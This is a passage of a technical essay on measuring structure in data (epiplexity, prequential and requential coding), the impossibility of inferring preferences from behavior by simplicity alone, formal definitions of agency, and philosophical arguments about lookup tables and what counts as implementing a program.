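*Prequential coding* uses the loss curve. The network reads the training data one token at a time (a token is a small unit of data, such as a character). At step i it encodes the next token Z_i in log2 1/P_i(Z_i) bits and then learns from it. A receiver who starts with the same network can decode each token and repeat the same update, so the full message describes both the data and the final network P_M. Subtracting what the data would cost under the final network leaves an estimate for the network alone:

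|P| ≈ Σ (log2 1/P_i(Z_i) − log2 1/P_M(Z_i))

The epiplexity estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits per token to 2 over the first million tokens and then stays flat, the estimate is one million bits, however long the flat part lasts. The estimate is zero for noise because the loss never falls, and small for a trivial pattern because the loss falls at once.

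The subtraction is only a heuristic. Both terms are upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds isn't necessarily a bound on anything. The rule that justifies the subtraction also fails under time limits, so a program of the estimated length might exist but run too slowly.

Requential coding produces an actual code for a network. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full. It trains a student network with the help of a teacher network, which usually learns from the real data. At each step, the student generates numbered candidate samples from a shared random seed. The teacher accepts one by a rule that makes the accepted samples follow the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on it. The code records only the number of the accepted candidate. On average this takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, the number of extra bits needed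 to encode the teacher's samples with the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. If the two networks agree, each step adds almost no bits, even when the data are very noisy. A receiver can rebuild the student from these numbers without access to the teacher.

Encoding a network this way could require on the order of 2^KL candidates per step, so researchers calculate the code's length without producing the code.

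For a network with N parameters, training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and evaluating M tokens of data takes another 2NM. Both count toward the time limit. A network with 100 million parameters that trains on five billion tokens and then evaluates five billion uses 4 × 10^18 operations. The trials needed to find good training settings don't count toward the limit.

Finzi and colleagues compared the prequential and requential estimates on four groups of datasets. The prequential estimate was typically several times larger, but the two correlated well within each group. Requential coding took 2 to 10 times as long.

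### What the experiments found

One experiment used cellular automata, rows of 0s and 1s in which a rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Transformers had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, they quickly learned to predict perfectly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, the loss never fell, so time-bounded entropy was maximal and there was no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high.

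These numbers don't follow from the definition, which takes the minimum over all programs. A direct simulation of rule 30 updates 64 cells 48 times, or 3,072 updates per row. The test data of 100 million tokens contain about 1.6 million rows, so simulating all of them takes about 5 billion updates. A transformer with a million parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to evaluate the same data. A short simulator would therefore predict every cell with far less computation than the transformer uses, so rule 30's true epiplexity would be small and its entropy almost zero. The experiment instead measures epiplexity and entropy relative to a transformer trained in the standard way. Finzi and colleagues note in a footnote that the definition could be restricted to models that a given architecture and training method can reach, and this restricted version fits their results better.

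Another experiment let some networks use the simulation by writing out 16 states, four steps apart, on the way to predicting a row after 64 steps of rule 54. Other networks predicted the row directly. At low compute budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose with the budget. Above a threshold, the step-by-step networks gave the shorter description, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks learned many rules about moving patterns and their collisions, whereas the others probably learned the simple update rule. As with the lookup table and the direct rule above, the observer with less time needs the longer model.

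Hidden information can also make a model larger than the program that produced the data. In one test, rule 30 ran for four steps on 32 cells, and the network's input left out up to five of the starting cells. The loss converged to one bit per hidden cell, but the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network tried every combination. Epiplexity rose too. In an easier test, sequences of eight symbols followed random transition probabilities, some of which were included in the network's input. Epiplexity was highest when some probabilities were given and some hidden, because the network then had to learn both to use the given ones and to infer the hidden ones, an inference the generating program never performs.

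The order of the data also matters to an observer with limited time. Such an observer can easily predict a product from its prime factors, but not the factors from the product, even though Shannon entropy is the same in either order. Finzi and colleagues prove that time-bounded entropy depends on the order if one-way permutations exist. These are one-way functions that map the set of n-bit strings onto itself without collisions.

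They tested a natural case by training transformers of 1 to 160 million parameters on chess games, written either as the moves followed by the final board or as the board followed by the moves. The moves were harder to predict when the board came first, and both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were higher. After further training on 50,000 examples each, the two groups were equally accurate on chess puzzles, but the board-first models were significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

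The estimates for natural data used five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small grayscale images, with a budget of 6 × 10^18 operations. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, even though images had the most total information. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was random, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels.

For larger datasets, published scaling laws give a rough idea. Suppose that with a very large network the loss after D tokens exceeds its minimum by (D0/D)^β, where D0 and β depend on the kind of data. With unlimited computation, the prequential estimate for a dataset of M tokens is then

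S = β/(1 − β) × D0^β × M^(1−β)

With the constants that Finzi and colleagues use for language (β = 0.285 and D0 = 1.49 billion), a trillion tokens have an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes), or about 3 percent of their total information. For 32-by-32-pixel images, the formula gives about 5 billion bits. The comparison between text and images is more reliable than either number because the method tends to overestimate.

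### How far the estimates depend on the learner

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that using one architecture and one training method, instead of all programs, is a source of error. They expect this error to have little effect on which of two datasets scores higher when the gap is large. That seems reasonable for text and images, but rule 30 shows that the error can make a fully predictable process look like noise.

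The choice of network also matters. Using requential coding, Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks reach the same loss with a shorter code, even as the number of parameters grows a hundredfold. The larger networks also use more computation, which may partly explain the shorter code. A requential code gets longer with every training step, so it still includes information the network has since forgotten.

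The new code separates noise from structure much better than the full prequential code. With it, Qiu and colleagues measured little structure in random and repeating strings, a substantial amount in images, and the most in text, using datasets of five billion tokens. The full prequential code, which includes the data, gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text.

*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (January 2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity that doesn't depend on how learning happens, and treats the physical resources that learning uses as a separate matter. Epiplexity as defined by P* is independent of the learning process, but any estimate obtained from a loss curve depends on it.

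The word "epiplexity" now has more than one meaning. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) also uses it for the mutual information between an agent's internal state and its environment, a quantity with no time limit. In *Financial Epiplexity*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) applies the original idea to markets and argues that epiplexity depends on the representation of the data, the task and the budget, not on the data alone. For example, the output of a financial crisis simulator may contain a great deal for a model to learn, but its epiplexity can collapse if the model is given the simulator's code.

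Finzi and colleagues suggest that high epiplexity may help a model generalize to new tasks, though they stress that it doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular one. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call this hypothesis largely untested. To test it, they trained five networks of 124 million parameters, each on 15 billion tokens of a different kind of text, and gave all five the same seven tasks. Epiplexity correlated strongly with average accuracy (r = 0.88, p = 0.05), while the size of the networks' weights did not (r = 0.01). These correlations rest on only five data points, so they are suggestive at best.

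They also built a method that repeatedly chooses the kinds of text expected to add the most epiplexity. The table compares its average accuracy on ten tasks with that of ordinary sampling and ADO, an earlier method that favors text on which the loss is falling quickly.

| Parameters | Ordinary sampling | ADO | Choosing by epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

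The smaller network's gain over ADO is within the variation between training runs. The larger network's gain is half a percentage point, which exceeds that variation but is still small.

Training a network directly to increase its epiplexity requires another approximation. One version estimates structure from the spectrum of the network's internal features, meaning how strongly they vary in each direction. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) shows that when the total variation is fixed, this objective favors spreading it more evenly across directions. This objective therefore also has a degenerate solution, because a network can raise its score by evening out the variation without making its features more useful.

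## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

Two-part codes separate the structure in a record from its random details. To infer someone's preferences, an observer must instead separate what the person wants from how they go about getting it. Suppose a woman takes one of eight dishes in a canteen every day. She usually takes the soup, but when the cake is at eye level she takes the cake. Most people would say that she wants to eat healthily and sometimes gives in to temptation. Her choices are equally consistent with her loving cake but only noticing it when it is right in front of her.

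Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the study of how to infer goals from behavior, usually avoid this ambiguity by assuming that people choose the best action, apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, conclude that a preference for simple explanations could not replace that assumption, even if it also penalizes long running times.

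In their setup, the observer already knows the person's entire *policy* π, which gives an action for every possible state, including states that never occur. A *reward* R assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each state. A *planner* p is any function that turns a reward into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A *planner-reward pair* explains the policy if

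p(R) = π

Further observation can't help identify the person's reward function, because the observer can already predict everything the person would do. Without more assumptions, every reward function R is possible, since for any R there is a planner that ignores it and returns the person's policy π.

### Three pairs that fit anybody

The first degenerate pair combines an *indifferent planner*, which returns π whatever reward it is given, with a reward that is zero everywhere. On this account, the woman in the canteen wants nothing, and her planner contains the rule for what she takes.

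The second pair uses a *greedy planner*, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward, R_π, is 1 for the action that the policy chooses and 0 for every other action. Under this pair, the woman wants only to do what she does, and she always succeeds. The third pair uses an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward, and its reward is −R_π, so the woman always does what she least wants to do.

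The indifferent pair puts all the information about the behavior in the planner, and the greedy pair puts it all in the reward, so they are again the two extremes of a two-part code. The indifferent planner is like a model that contains the whole record. The greedy planner is like an interpreter, because it is a loop over eight dishes that would work for anyone.

An assistant that tried to satisfy these rewards would behave very differently depending on which one it had. With a reward of zero, it could do anything. With R_π, it would help the woman to the cake whenever the cake was at eye level, and with −R_π, it would try to stop her from eating the food she chose.

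The argument that these pairs are almost as short as possible takes two steps. Running any suitable planner on its reward produces the policy, so the policy's complexity can exceed the pair's by only a small constant a. In the other direction, a short piece of code turns a program for the policy into the indifferent pair, at a cost of b bits. For every pair (p, R) that explains π, therefore,

K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

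If a + b is 200 bits, the claim that the woman wants nothing is at most 200 bits longer than the shortest explanation of her behavior. The same argument applies to the other two pairs, because R_π can be written with just a program for the policy and a comparison, and the greedy planner with just a loop. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which the sensible pair takes a single bit. They call a language reasonable if it can express these conversions in short programs.

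Sensible pairs have mirror images too. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward before planning, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The sensible pair might describe someone who wants to eat healthily but is sometimes tempted by cake. The negated pair would then describe someone who wants to eat unhealthily but is so bad at pursuing that goal that she usually eats soup. Negating the pair adds two changes of sign to the description.

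Even a few extra bits can matter, since 20 of them make an explanation about a million times less likely under Solomonoff's prior. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language and can be negative. Engineers often write programs that minimize a loss instead of maximizing a reward, and in a language designed for this, the negated pair may be the shorter one. Nothing in the code shows whether the number it computes is something the person wants or something she avoids.

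### What a charge for time changes

The greedy pair looks wasteful. To find the best of eight actions, the planner runs the reward program on each one, and the reward program runs the entire policy each time to check whether it would choose that action. A penalty for running time might therefore rule this pair out. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea in an appendix, using versions of Kt and KT. Their Kt adds the lengths of the planner and the reward program to the logarithm of their joint running time, and their KT adds the lengths to the running time itself.

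If the policy takes 2^20 steps (about a million) to choose an action, the greedy pair takes 8 × 2^20 = 2^23 steps. The extra time adds only 3 bits under Kt, but under KT it adds 2^23 − 2^20 = 7,340,032. Under KT, any sensible pair that runs as fast as the policy would therefore be simpler than the greedy pair unless it were more than seven million bits longer. A fixed limit such as 2^22 steps would exclude the greedy pair.

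But this cost disappears if the planner may read the source code of the reward program. The construction has two parts:

1. A wrapper W turns the policy's program into a reward program. Given a state and an action, it runs the policy on that state and returns 1 if the policy chooses that action, and 0 otherwise. This is just R_π written in a standard form.
2. A second wrapper, W′, goes around the greedy planner. It first checks whether the reward program has the form W(policy). If so, it takes out the policy, runs it once and returns the chosen action. Otherwise it runs the ordinary greedy planner.

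W′ computes the same function as the greedy planner. For a reward of the form R_π, the action with the highest reward is always the one the policy chooses, so W′ can run the policy once instead of eight times. A similar wrapper works for the anti-greedy pair.

Suppose the wrappers add 200 bits of code and 1,000 steps for checking the form. Both numbers are guesses. The table shows how much more complex each pair is than the policy itself, ignoring the short code for the basic planners and the zero reward.

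| Pair | Extra cost under Kt | Extra cost under KT |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy planner, R_π | 3 | 7,340,032 |
| Greedy planner, R_π, with wrappers | about 200 | about 1,200 |

The wrappers increase the total under Kt, because they add 200 bits of code and save only 3 bits of time, but under KT they remove nearly all of the penalty.

This penalty never applied to the indifferent planner, which doesn't use the reward and just runs the policy once and returns the result. It therefore remains almost as simple as any explanation can be, even if planners are barred from reading source code.

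Running any planner on its reward gives a program for the policy, with almost the same length and running time as the original planner and reward. Storing this program as an indifferent planner hardly changes the score, whether the charge is for length alone, for time or for the logarithm of time. A time charge can change which program for the policy is best, but that whole program can still be called a planner and paired with a reward of zero.

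All these measures charge for reproducing the woman's choices, which the pairs do equally well. The pairs differ when somebody uses the reward to help her, but none of the measures accounts for that use.

Limiting the length of only one part does not help either, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally long. This excludes the three pairs above, but one could still build a degenerate pair that meets the requirement, by explaining the behavior in half of the states with an indifferent planner and in the other half with a greedy one.

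### Could the sensible pair be the shortest?

The argument so far shows that degenerate pairs are close to the minimum, but the sensible pair could be too. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people's judgments about rationality are complicated. In experiments on *anchoring*, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify how large such effects are for this particular person. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake, but cultures and individuals disagree about this, and the same person's answers may depend on the order of the questions. Finally, people have tried for centuries to derive human goals from behavior without finding a simple method.

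These arguments support a conjecture that the paper does not prove. When a draft was reviewed for the machine learning conference NIPS in 2018, one reviewer complained that it simply assumed the biases were complex even for somebody who knows the policy, and pointed out that the result means little if the constant for converting between pairs is large. The authors' reply convinced the reviewer on the first point.

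Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objected that the sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. Human behavior comes from a large and messy brain, so any program for it will be long. If the shortest program works by applying a realistic planner to a realistic reward, the degenerate pairs must also contain that planner and reward, plus a little extra code. A search from shortest to longest would then find the sensible pair first.

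Kokotajlo also argued that the reasoning proves too much, because it applies equally to physics. A theory of physics combines laws with initial conditions. One degenerate theory has empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that ever happens, and another has laws that do nothing and initial conditions that contain all of history. Yet most people don't conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature. Armstrong answered that physicists mainly want predictions, which they can get from every split that produces the correct events, whereas somebody who wants to satisfy a person's preferences needs the right split. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and that under a law that lists all events, nothing would have changed.

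Kokotajlo did not think length alone was enough either. The shortest program for a person's policy might simulate a world whose inhabitants write that policy down, much like the simulated worlds that could influence Solomonoff's prior. He therefore expected something like a speed prior to suit a finite mind better, and thought the sensible pair might be the best under that measure. Armstrong answered that the appendix covers speed priors. The appendix does show that the indifferent pair is close to the minimum under a speed prior, but it doesn't show that the sensible pair is far from it.

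Armstrong's main answer was that a sensible pair contains information that the degenerate pairs lack. From a sensible pair, one can calculate how far the person's choice falls short of the best choice in every state. The indifferent and greedy degenerate pairs imply that the person never errs, and the anti-greedy pair implies the same error every time. The sensible pair must therefore be at least about as long as the shortest program that produces both the policy and this complicated list of errors. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* (Armstrong, 2021) concludes that biases and preferences together contain more information than behavior, so behavior alone can't determine them.

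Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, describes a chocolate auction in which bidders do best by bidding what the chocolate is worth to them. One bidder offers more for milk chocolate than for dark, and her bids also move toward a random number that the auctioneer mentions first. She might prefer milk chocolate, she might prefer dark but be swayed by the word "sweet" in the description of the milk chocolate, or the description might actually change how much she enjoys it. The random number might bias her, or she might like naming numbers close to ones she has just heard. Pairing each of the three explanations of her higher bids for milk chocolate with each of the two explanations of the number's effect gives six combinations that predict the same bids. Picking one takes log2(6), or about 2.6 bits, of information that the bids don't contain.

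One experiment is to let her choose the number. If she enjoys nearby numbers, she should choose a low one and pay less. But if she doesn't choose a low one, we can explain that by adding another preference. Armstrong argues that the addition looks contrived to us because we already assume that people want money and are reasonably good at getting it.

Kokotajlo was not persuaded by the argument from information. He argued that if the sensible pair is the shortest program for the policy, then anyone who has that program already has the biases, without needing any extra bits. Saying that the policy and the biases together must take more bits than the policy alone therefore assumes that he is wrong. Armstrong accepted that a simple route from the policy to the biases might exist, but said that someone would have to show it, and that the lack of a known route was evidence against it. The exchange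 ended with neither convinced.

That last piece of evidence seems weak. If a million programs no longer than the sensible one reproduce the policy, 20 bits are enough to identify the sensible one among them. And if the sensible program has the lowest Kt, Levin search is a short program that finds it. Levin search would take far too long to run, so the failure of philosophers and economists to find a practical method is little evidence that no short method exists.

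But the search would return only a program, and somebody would still have to decide which part of it is the goal. Kokotajlo himself expects the simplest program for a human to have many components, and he expects people to disagree about which of them an assistant should serve and which it should correct. This difficulty supports Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion better than the count of biases does, because it would remain even if the shortest program described the person's mind perfectly.

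### The premises behind the result

The indifferent pair is securely known to have near-minimal length, given a reasonable language and a free choice of planner, and no penalty on computation time changes this. The claim that the sensible pair is much longer is still a conjecture. The practical conclusion can hold without it, because even if the pairs were equally long, several very different goals would remain plausible under the prior.

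Armstrong noted that two bits of information are enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs. Other pairs that are almost as degenerate then take their place, and he thinks that excluding those too amounts to more or less specifying the sensible pair by hand. He and Mindermann call the necessary additions *normative assumptions*, which concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree when they judge each other's mistakes.

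Another premise is that the observer sees only behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She might estimate from the cards that she will probably win, and call because she wants the money. Or she might judge from her opponent's confidence that she will probably lose, and call because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. Different programs would produce the same call in these two cases, so an observer who looked inside Alice's program could learn what she wants, but only if they could tell what its variables stand for.

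The remaining option is to restrict the planner. Two formal definitions of agency do this.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask whether it makes sense to attribute goals to a system at all. They call a system a *device* if one describes it directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an *agent* if one describes it by a goal. An agent's planner picks the best action for the goal, except for a random fraction of mistakes. They give the two kinds of description equal prior probability, so after some observed behavior

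P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities of that behavior averaged over all agents and all devices. A neural network that plays go well, for example, is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers when described as a device, but "it wants to win at go" is short.

In this scheme, the indifferent planner with zero reward is a device. It is therefore a legitimate alternative to the agent explanation rather than a degenerate case of it, and the agent explanation is preferred only if the agent's goal makes the behavior easier to describe.

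With a prior based on length alone, this comparison can provide only limited evidence for agency, however long one watches. A device is any program, so it may contain a planner and a goal. If the planner takes 500 bits, the best device description is at most about 500 bits longer than the best agent description. A reference machine with a built-in planner would reduce this limit to almost nothing.

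Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior for devices, which penalizes a device for the time its planner takes. But they don't penalize agents for planning time, so any device can avoid the penalty if it is described as an agent whose goal is to do what the device does, which is the greedy pair again. Everything might then look like an agent. To prevent this, they propose penalizing the length of a goal twice.

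Whether this is enough depends on the speed prior. Take a 600-bit device that runs for t steps, and ignore the few bits needed to turn it into a goal. Its complexity as an agent is now 1,200 bits. Under S_Kt, its complexity as a device is 600 + log2 t, so the agent description is simpler only above 2^600 steps. Under S_Fast, which already counts a device's length twice, that becomes 1,200 + log2 t, and the agent description is still simpler. Counting agents' planning time would be fairer, but a device with a built-in planner would then have the same time penalty as the agent, and the 500-bit limit would return.

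The experiments use neither prior. A triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The devices choose a direction based on the last move and the cell in front, and the agents head for one of the balloons. The odds below follow from the probabilities Orseau and colleagues report.

| Path of the triangle | Approximate odds |
|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 300 million to 1 for a device |
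| Straight to a balloon | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 12 to 1 for a device |
| Changes target midway; agents have one fixed goal | 1 trillion to 1 for a device |
| Same path; agents may switch goals | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |

The last two rows describe the same behavior, but the verdict reverses because the second version allows a planner that occasionally changes its mind. The result therefore depends heavily on which planners the observer considers.

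### Counting the bits that serve a goal

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes a measure of how strongly a policy π pursues some goal:

g(π) = max [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The maximum is over all computable goals U and all universal machines M, where M's Solomonoff prior gives the agent's beliefs. The minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve U at least as well as π does, given those beliefs. A policy scores highly if some goal is short to state but no short program achieves it as well as the policy does.

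Kosoy shows that a computable policy's score can't exceed the policy's complexity by more than a constant, and interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency. Changing the reference machine changes the score only by a constant. AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, which predicts with Solomonoff's prior and always maximizes expected reward. Its score is infinite because no computable policy does as well.

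Degenerate goals score badly under this definition. A goal that rewards exactly what the policy does is about as long as the policy, so the difference is around zero. A constant goal also gives about zero, since the shortest policy achieves it equally well. The anti-greedy planner can't appear, because the definition only considers how well a policy achieves its goal. Kosoy therefore disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann and expects that one can infer goals from behavior, at least for strongly agentic policies. But this result depends on assuming that agents try to maximize something, which Armstrong and Mindermann would count as a normative assumption.

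The inference also has limits. Kosoy first conjectured that AIXI's policy determines its goal almost uniquely, then agreed with a commenter that this was false as stated, because the goal can be changed in situations the policy never lets happen without changing the policy. Kosoy expects the inferred goal to be more or less exact only as the score goes to infinity. In that limit, the agent is already optimal, so an assistant with the same abilities couldn't improve on it.

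Another commenter noticed that, because the measure has no time charge, a short general program that searches for the best action can pursue a short goal extremely well and still have a low score. The score is low because the program, combined with the goal, is itself a short policy that does just as well.

In go, the maximum score depends heavily on the kind of charge. If the code for exhaustive search takes 500 bits beyond the goal, no player can score more than about 500 on the goal of winning, because exhaustive search plays perfectly. With about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns, that search takes roughly 250^150 steps. Replacing K(π′) with a Kt-style charge would add only about 1,200 bits, so the maximum would still be low. With a fixed limit or a charge for every step, exhaustive search would no longer set the maximum, and a fast, strong player could score up to the length of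 the shortest fast program that plays as well. That length could be millions of bits, though nobody knows how short such a program can be.

Kosoy replied that this was why the version without time limits was only a toy model, and that a realistic one would have to account for computation. Adding a limit to Solomonoff's prior typically gives agents that are computable but still far too slow, so Kosoy plans to find a new language in which short descriptions of the world are also easy to plan with. In a later review of the post, Kosoy reported some preliminary results but said the problem was still very much open.

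## When a system counts as running a program: charging for the translation

Very different programs can produce the same behavior, so behavior alone does not reveal an agent's goals. Philosophers of mind face this problem when they ask whether a machine that talks like a person must be intelligent. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argued against defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever the judge types, because a lookup table could satisfy that definition.

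### A machine that looks up every reply

Block imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which at least one side talks sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It can answer anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

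To estimate the machine's size, suppose a conversation has 1,000 characters and uses 64 symbols. Each character takes 6 bits, so there are 2^6000 possible conversations, or about 10^1806. Block also describes a tree that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half of the characters, the tree has about 2^3000 branches, or about 10^903. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) cites a rough limit of 10^122 bits for any observable process. A list of every possible 68-character text would exceed that limit.

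With random access, finding a reply still takes only a few thousand steps, because the text so far, at most 6,000 bits, is the address of the entry. In a three-dimensional memory, a lookup would take about 2^2000 steps.

Suppose a direct program could converse equally well with 2^40 bits of code and 2^50 steps per reply (both numbers are invented). A third machine could use the direct program to write out the whole table, then look up its replies.

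| Machine | Bits of code and data at the start | Bits stored while running | Steps before first reply | Steps per later reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | about 2^6000 | about 2^6000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Direct program | 2^40 | about 2^40 | 2^50 | 2^50 |
| Table writer | about 2^40 | about 2^6000 | about 2^6050 | 6,000 |

Penalizing only running time favors the stored table, while limiting storage favors the direct program. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't rule out the table, because a short program that writes the table counts as a short description of it. To rule it out, an observer has to count the bits the machine stores, not the bits needed to describe them.

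The table writer is also a different object from the table. Someone could learn how the replies arise by studying the writer, because it contains the direct program, but the table holds only the replies. Block adds that the table would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, without programmers.

Small tables are common in ordinary thinking. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of someone who knows the product of two single-digit numbers by heart. She can still work out products she hasn't memorized, which Block's machine cannot do.

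### What a size limit settles

Aaronson argues that because the table is finite, some computer program could in principle pass the Turing test. Anyone who thinks no program could pass therefore has to base their case on resources such as time and memory.

Aaronson names the computer scientist Stuart Shieber among several earlier writers who asked whether these resources grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. They were discussing John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a program. As Aaronson summarizes the argument from size, readers of Searle's example are led to imagine something as simple as a lookup table, but such a table could not fit into the universe. A program small and fast enough to exist would need representations of concepts and some ability to learn and reason. If a machine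 the size of a room converses sensibly for an hour, we can infer that it isn't just looking up stored conversations. Aaronson finds this interesting but is reluctant to conclude that a program could be conscious *because* it is compact.

Block had anticipated the objection. He estimated that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. The definition of intelligence is a claim about a concept, so a single possible counterexample refutes it, even one that would need different laws of physics.

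The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding to the definition a requirement that the machine avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine. He also found the requirement ambiguous. It could mean that a machine only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over, in which case a cleverly compressed table might qualify, or that it has to avoid the explosion altogether, in which case people might not qualify.

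The condition also would not exclude a computer that simulates every particle in a person's body, because the simulation's work grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation. Block thinks such a computer is arguably not intelligent. It would be far smaller than the table but far slower than the person, so a charge for time would count against it even though a size limit would not.

The two arguments are compatible. Block shows that giving sensible replies isn't enough to make a machine intelligent by definition, but such replies can still be good evidence of how a real machine works inside, as the argument from size shows.

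### Programs in rocks and walls

Block's programmers put all the content into the machine's memory, but in 1988 Hilary Putnam gave a way to put it into the description of the machine instead. He claimed that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, which is a program with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Searle claimed that his wall could be seen as running the word processor WordStar.

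Chalmers (1996) explains Putnam's construction in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. A rock changes constantly in small ways, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let s1 to s7 be its states during the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, and suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. We define physical state a as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and physical state b as "s2, s4 or s6". The rock then goes through the sequence abababa, as the program requires. For a different program, we would group the seven states differently.

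The definitions of a and b supply all the computation. They form a lookup table from minutes to program states, and whoever writes it has to know what the program does at each step.

Chalmers replies that a system runs a program only if it would also take the right steps in situations that don't arise. If something had jostled the rock at 12:03, state b might not have followed state a. A program may also have a rule leading from C to D that this run never uses, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule. The rock therefore matches one *trace* of the program, the sequence of states in a single run, but not the program itself.

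Chalmers shows that this reply needs a further condition. A rock with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set would implement every automaton that takes no inputs. A system that also records all its inputs implements every automaton that gives the same outputs. With such a record attached, a device that always prints zero would count as one that tests whether each number is prime and then prints zero either way.

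Chalmers therefore requires the program's state to consist of separate components, each with its own region of the physical system. The components must influence one another as the program's rules prescribe. A false implementation can still meet these requirements if every component stores a copy of all the others at each step. With three components, the system grows by a factor of 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, in 100 steps, so no such system could run for long in our universe. But Chalmers doesn't think its size is enough to rule it out, because it remains logically possible and still seems to have the wrong causal structure. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, but leaves the details open.

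Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, namely that over a finite period every open physical system implements the trace of a program's run. Chalmers mentions a related worry from Tim Maudlin. Cutting a connection that a system isn't using changes what the system would have done, but it is hard to believe that this could affect the system's conscious experience. The worry has some force for theories of consciousness but less for explanations of behavior, because the unused rules determine what the system will do when its inputs change.

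### Does the system make the task cheaper?

Aaronson answers Putnam and Searle by counting the work of translation. His example is a waterfall in which each initial state leads to a different final state. If we label each initial state with a chess position and the corresponding final state with a good move, the waterfall plays chess well under those labels.

To play chess with a waterfall, somebody has to encode the position as an initial state of the water, let it fall, and decode the final state into a move. But knowing which move each final state should stand for requires finding good moves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess-playing algorithm that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good algorithm that doesn't and needs about as much time and memory.

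We can test whether a system performs a computation by checking whether access to it reduces the computation we have to do ourselves, including the translation. Suppose finding a good chess move takes a billion steps. With a chess computer, entering the position and reading off the answer might take a thousand. With the waterfall, the translation takes about a billion steps, so using it doesn't reduce the work.

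The conjecture is unproved and requires a "reasonable" encoding of the waterfall's states. One might object that this requirement assumes the conclusion. Aaronson answers that every computational problem presupposes an encoding. For example, factoring would be trivial if numbers were given as lists of their prime factors, but nobody would call that a solution. This answer is fair, but it doesn't include a general definition of a reasonable encoding.

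It is also unclear how much computation a translation may use. Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they compare problems solvable in polynomial time. If the translation may also take polynomial time, any of these problems can be translated into any other, because the translator can solve the first problem without using the second. Theorists usually limit the translator's working memory to about log n bits for an input of n bits, or about 20 bits for an input of a million bits. Aaronson concludes that the translation must use a kind of computation too weak to solve either problem by itself.

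Where we draw the line therefore depends on the task. For the box whose lamp lights when an odd number of its twenty switches are up, tracking whether the count is odd takes only one bit of memory, so even a translator with very little memory could compute the answer without the box. To show that the box does any of the computation, we would have to restrict the translation further, for example by letting it rename individual switches but not combine them.

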